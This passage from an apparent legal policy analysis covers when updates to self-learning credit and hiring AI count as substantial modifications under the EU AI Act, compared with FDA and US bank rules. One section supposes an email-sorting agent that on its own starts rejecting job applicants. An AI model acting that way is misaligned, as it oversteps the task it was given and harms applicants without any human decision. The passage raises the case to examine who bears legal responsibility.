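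The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A lender whose staff retrain a model every month would therefore probably rely on the general definition, while the provider of a system that adapts itself automatically would need the exception in Article 43(4).

The Act does not specify how precise a plan must be. For version 1 of the small credit model, the lender could set a range around each weight:

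- income: between 1.5 and 2.5;
- years at current address: between 0.5 and 1.5;
- missed payments: between −4 and −2.

Version 2 would fall outside this plan, because its weights for income and missed payments are 3 and −1. But even the plan's ranges allow very different scores. The applicant with an income of 30,000 euros, four years at her address and one missed payment could score anywhere from 4.5 + 2 − 4 = 2.5 to 7.5 + 6 − 2 = 11.5. With a pass mark of 10, the lender could refuse her one month and accept her the next while staying within the plan.

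A neural network has too many weights for ranges like these to be very useful, so its provider would have to set limits on its behaviour instead, such as a maximum error rate or a maximum difference between groups. The plan for a hiring assistant that accumulates memory could list what the assistant may learn. It might be allowed to infer that a recruiter accepts less experience than the advertisement specifies, but not that the recruiter prefers recent graduates.

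CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan that covers more changes takes more testing at the start but avoids new assessments later. A provider that approves its own plan has a reason to write a broad one and test only part of it. A plan that says only "the system will adapt to user feedback" should not be enough, because it identifies the source of the changes without describing or limiting them.

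A plan also has to cover small changes that add up. Suppose a hiring tool initially shortlists men and women at the same rate, and each monthly update widens the gap by 0.8 percentage points. If the plan only requires each version to stay within 1 point of the previous one, every update passes. If it also limits the total gap to 5 points, the sixth update passes at 4.8 and the seventh fails at 5.6. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, could require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also says the benefits should be weighed against the extra work. Such checks seem necessary for a system that learns from every case, because no single update may ever be large enough to notice.

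### Feedback loops and monitoring after release

A system that learns from its own results can reinforce its mistakes. If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires its provider to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The article defines such feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

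In the earlier recruitment example, the recruiter read only the first 50 of 300 applications. If the tool learns from the recruiter's choices, it learns nothing about the other 250. Suppose it starts by ranking people with career breaks slightly too low. Fewer of them reach the first 50, so the recruiter hires fewer of them, and the tool learns to rate them as weaker candidates. The vendor could reduce the problem by having the recruiter also read 20 applications chosen at random from the rest. This is harder for a lender, which can learn whether refused applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them.

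*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and notes that there had been little earlier research on these rules. One practical difficulty is that a design duty applies before release, but a feedback loop may take months to appear.

Article 72 partly fills that gap. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For a self-evolving system, this monitoring may be the provider's only way to find out that the system has gone beyond the plan.

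The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in the AI Omnibus and instead told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The high-risk rules begin to apply to credit and hiring systems only three months later, so many providers will have to design their monitoring without the template.

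### Who becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or puts its own name on one. The same applies if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system.

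This could be a serious problem for an employer that only meant to adjust a tool, because it would have to assess a model it did not build and write technical documentation for it. The AI Omnibus therefore specifies that the original provider must provide, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. Breaches of these duties can be punished by fines. A provider is exempt from the duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, but that exemption is of little use to a vendor whose hiring tool was high-risk from the start.

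CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor could therefore keep updating a tool that a customer has retrained, without either company knowing how the changes interact. If the customer then had to explain a rejection, it might not know which company's change was responsible.

### A recruitment tool changed in several ways

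CERRE tests the rules on hypothetical cases, several of which resemble what employers do now. Its work on this subject had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents and that its research is independent. These companies would benefit from its recommendation that routine updates generally not require a new assessment. But the cases are fair, and the proposal for periodic checks would add to companies' work.

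In the main case, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The human resources department also starts using it to evaluate staff for promotion. The department enters performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or test the tool, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them, in which case the retailer would become the provider.

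CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves the answers open. The table gives the answers that seem to fit the Act's wording best.

| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Deployer | Probably, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Deployer | Not if the vendor planned and tested this; otherwise it depends on the effect on accuracy and bias |
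| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Deployer | Probably not, if the settings stay within a range the vendor tested |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Provider | Probably, unless the plan covers the replacement and the new model passes the planned tests |

Using the tool for all vacancies is a harder case than the table suggests. Recruitment is a single use in Annex III, so the tool stays within the same legal category. But the definition refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and a profile of a good shop assistant may be a poor basis for choosing an accountant. CERRE asks for guidance on how far a system's use can expand within one listed use before the system must be assessed again.

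The change of settings puts different people on the shortlist without changing any code or training data, so looking only at the software is not enough. A vendor that offers adjustable weights should test the extreme settings as well as the default ones. If it has done so, the retailer can explain its choice of settings without becoming a provider.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found shifts in marking, so a vendor that replaces the language model cannot assume that the new one will rank candidates in the same way. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a company that modifies a general-purpose model instead of replacing it does not always become the provider of a new model, and that the Act does not say who is responsible for compliance when it doesn't. The documentation for the underlying model could then go out of date, even though the hiring tool's provider must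 still document the tool.

Vendors often test a new version by giving its output to some users while others keep the old one. CERRE says this could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's general research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate procedure for testing high-risk systems this way requires a test plan and the informed consent of the people involved, among other safeguards. A candidate ranked during such a trial has the same interest in an explanation as anyone else. The employer therefore needs a record of which version ranked her, since different versions may have ranked two people who applied on the same day.

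### When an update to one system degrades another

CERRE's second case is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and System C uses it to decide how easily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

The vendor of System A retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Suppose the old version put an elderly patient's risk at 12 percent and the new one puts it at 8. System C, which monitors patients more closely when A puts their risk at 10 percent or higher, now treats this patient as low-risk and waits longer before raising an alarm. A's new estimate may be correct, but C's vendor tested its alarms with the old estimates. C has become less safe although nobody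 has changed it, and A's update was not a substantial modification because A's plan covered it.

The duty to monitor interactions with other systems should help, but A's vendor may not know that C uses its output. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of that system's components. That requirement probably does not cover systems the hospital connected itself. The hospital is most likely to know about the connection, so it should ask each vendor for notice of any update and test the whole chain before accepting one.

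Lending decisions can also depend on a chain of systems. If a credit agency updates its score, a bank that uses the score in its own model may start refusing different people even though the bank's model hasn't changed. To explain such a refusal, the bank needs to have stored the agency's score, the version of that score, and the bank's own calculation.

Separate EU rules can also govern when a medical device must be reassessed. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the AI Act and those rules apply together to devices that continue to learn.

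### When an agent takes on a new purpose

The third case involves a general assistant built on a large language model. A company that uses it to build a tool for filtering job applicants has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company's status is less clear if recruiters still rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

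The problem gets harder if the assistant can plan and use other software. Suppose an employer asks it to clear a backlog of emails, and it sorts the job applications among them and sends rejections to the weakest applicants. Nobody decided to use it for recruitment. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, so the assistant's own behaviour does not easily fit the rule about changing that purpose. There is also no earlier assessment to compare this new use with, because the general assistant was not high-risk when its provider released it.

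CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases and asks the AI Office for guidance. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly address the problem. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The system could therefore be high-risk, but someone still has to be responsible for it. The employer seems the best choice if it gave the agent access to applications and permission to send emails, because it could have withheld either and can see what the agent did.

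If no person took part in the decision, a rejected candidate could rely on the GDPR without waiting for this dispute to end, because the GDPR applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

### Whether a loss of interpretability is enough

An update can make a system harder to explain without making it less accurate. For example, a lender that moves from logistic regression to thousands of decision trees may have to rely on computed reasons for the first time.

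CERRE lists interpretability, bias and robustness among the properties that could affect compliance if they change significantly. For interpretability, the legal basis would be Articles 13 and 14, which are both in Section 2 and cover interpreting a system's output. So if the lender's plan did not cover the change and its staff could no longer interpret the scores, the loss of interpretability alone should count as a substantial modification.

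The rule has two limits. The Act does not require interpretable models, so a provider could argue that a good tool for computing reasons keeps the new model compliant. Because Article 86 is not in Section 2, the provider could also argue that an update does not affect compliance if its only effect is that recruiters can no longer explain rankings to candidates. The Commission could close much of this gap by stating that a provider must test its explanations again whenever it changes the type of model.

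### Systems released before the rules apply

Under Article 111(2), almost none of the Act applies to credit and hiring tools released before 2 December 2027 unless their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs stay the same, but private lenders and employers have no such deadline.

The AI Omnibus made the exemption clearer and fairly generous. According to its recital 39, the exemption depends on when the provider lawfully released the first unit of a given type and model. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as its design remains unchanged.

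The Omnibus does not specify whether continuous learning changes a system's design. A vendor could argue that the design includes the way the system learns, so new weights or memories result from the design and do not change it. This reading is reasonable for a fraud model that applies the same learning rule to each new case.

The opposite argument starts from recital 177 of the original Act, which treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Learning counts as a substantial modification unless the provider planned it and assessed it in a conformity assessment, and an older system may never have had one. On this view, a system would lose its exemption if learning noticeably changed its rankings after December 2027.

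The better answer probably depends on what changes. Small adjustments by a fixed learning rule should not count as design changes, but a new underlying model, a new kind of data or a new tool should if it significantly affects compliance. An agent that rewrites its own code is the clearest case for ending the exemption, because the code is part of its design. A court would still have to decide how to treat a fixed rule that gradually produces a very different system.

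The exemption also appears to cover Article 86, so a candidate rejected in 2029 by an older tool might have no right to an explanation under the AI Act unless she could show that the tool's design had changed significantly. The evidence would be in the vendor's records, which she has no right to see.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this approach. In 2022 Congress confirmed that the agency may approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one, provided the device stays safe and effective.

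The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, including whether they will happen automatically and whether they will be the same at every hospital.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and how the manufacturer will release it.
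3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of how the modifications affect one another.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, but only a small minority have a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates, but manufacturers usually leave a model unchanged after release until they issue a new version. The FDA's experience is therefore more relevant to scheduled retraining than to self-evolving systems.

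The FDA's approach has one main advantage over the EU's rules for credit and hiring: someone other than the manufacturer approves the plan for changing the system. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague description or a weak test before the device reaches patients. The guidance also recommends telling users that a device has a plan and what has changed. But those users are mainly doctors, and the plan does not require anyone to explain a particular result to a patient.

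### Changes to bank models in the US

US bank supervisors have no similar system of prior approval for credit models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers check its design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. They also asked banks to review each model at least once a year, validate material changes, and document models well enough for someone unfamiliar with them to understand how they worked.

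In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that keeps the focus on validation and monitoring but excludes generative and agentic AI. Supervisors can still examine how a bank manages those systems under the bank's general duty to operate safely. But a conventional credit model now has more specific guidance than an agent that drafts a memo about the borrower, even though the agent's behaviour may be much harder to predict.

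This guidance mainly protects the bank. A validator wants to know whether the model will cause losses, and may approve an update that improves predictions overall even if the reasons it generates are poor. A good validator would also test those reasons, because inaccurate ones breach Regulation B and expose the bank to lawsuits. Employers have no federal equivalent of the FDA's plans or the banks' guidance. The closest rule for hiring tools is Colorado's requirement that developers tell deployers about material updates.

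### What these rules give the affected person

Suppose a lender's plan allows monthly retraining if the new version predicts defaults at least as well as the old one and keeps the difference in approval rates between men and women below 3 percentage points. Version 2 could pass both tests and still refuse the applicant who had waited a year on the lender's advice. The lender would have followed its plan, but she could not learn from the plan why she was refused.

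Such a plan can help applicants indirectly. Its tests can catch a version that treats a group badly, and the dated results can help an investigator establish which version was in use. The documentation goes to authorities and assessors, not to applicants. However, under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can then examine the records.

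Providers could make these plans far more useful by also covering explanations. Before each update, the lender would save a copy of the old version, check that its method for computing reasons accurately reflects how the new version makes decisions, and measure how much of the past year's advice would no longer work. If a third of the advice no longer worked, the lender could warn people before they acted on it. For a conventional credit model, this would take little extra work beyond the tests the lender already runs. The EU could partly base such a requirement on Annex IV, which requires providers to explain in the plan how the system will continue to meet the transparency rules in Section 2.

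### The Commission's unfinished guidelines

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 96* sets no deadline for them, although it requires guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety laws by August 2027. In June 2026, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification explain which systems the rules cover but don't address when a covered system needs a new assessment.

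Technical standards are also late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act was available, covering providers' quality management. The others were still in development.

The Commission has examples to follow. EU guidance on medical devices uses a flowchart with examples of significant and insignificant software changes. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely. CERRE proposes similar lists of examples for the AI Act, sorted by whether a change concerns the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards or the people responsible for it. The last category is useful because a company could weaken human oversight without changing the software, for example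 by giving reviewers half as much time.

### Testing the threshold

The Commission could test its guidelines before adopting them. It could collect a year of real updates from lenders and hiring vendors and ask several assessors to judge independently whether each update is substantial. If the assessors often disagreed, the guidelines would be too vague. Researchers could then run the old and new versions of each system on the same applications and check whether the updates that most often changed decisions, or the reasons given for them, were the ones marked substantial. The sample should include at least one system that learns continuously, and its versions should be compared over the whole year as well as month to month.

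The FDA could publish how many changes manufacturers have made under their plans, how many of those were automatic, and how often a new version failed its tests. If the plans almost never stop an update, either manufacturers are very careful or the limits are too loose, and the test results would help show which.

The Commission should clarify whether an improvement can "affect" compliance and whether a loss of interpretability is enough on its own to require a new assessment. Only the Court of Justice can give a final ruling on whether a system that was already learning before December 2027 may keep learning indefinitely without a first assessment.
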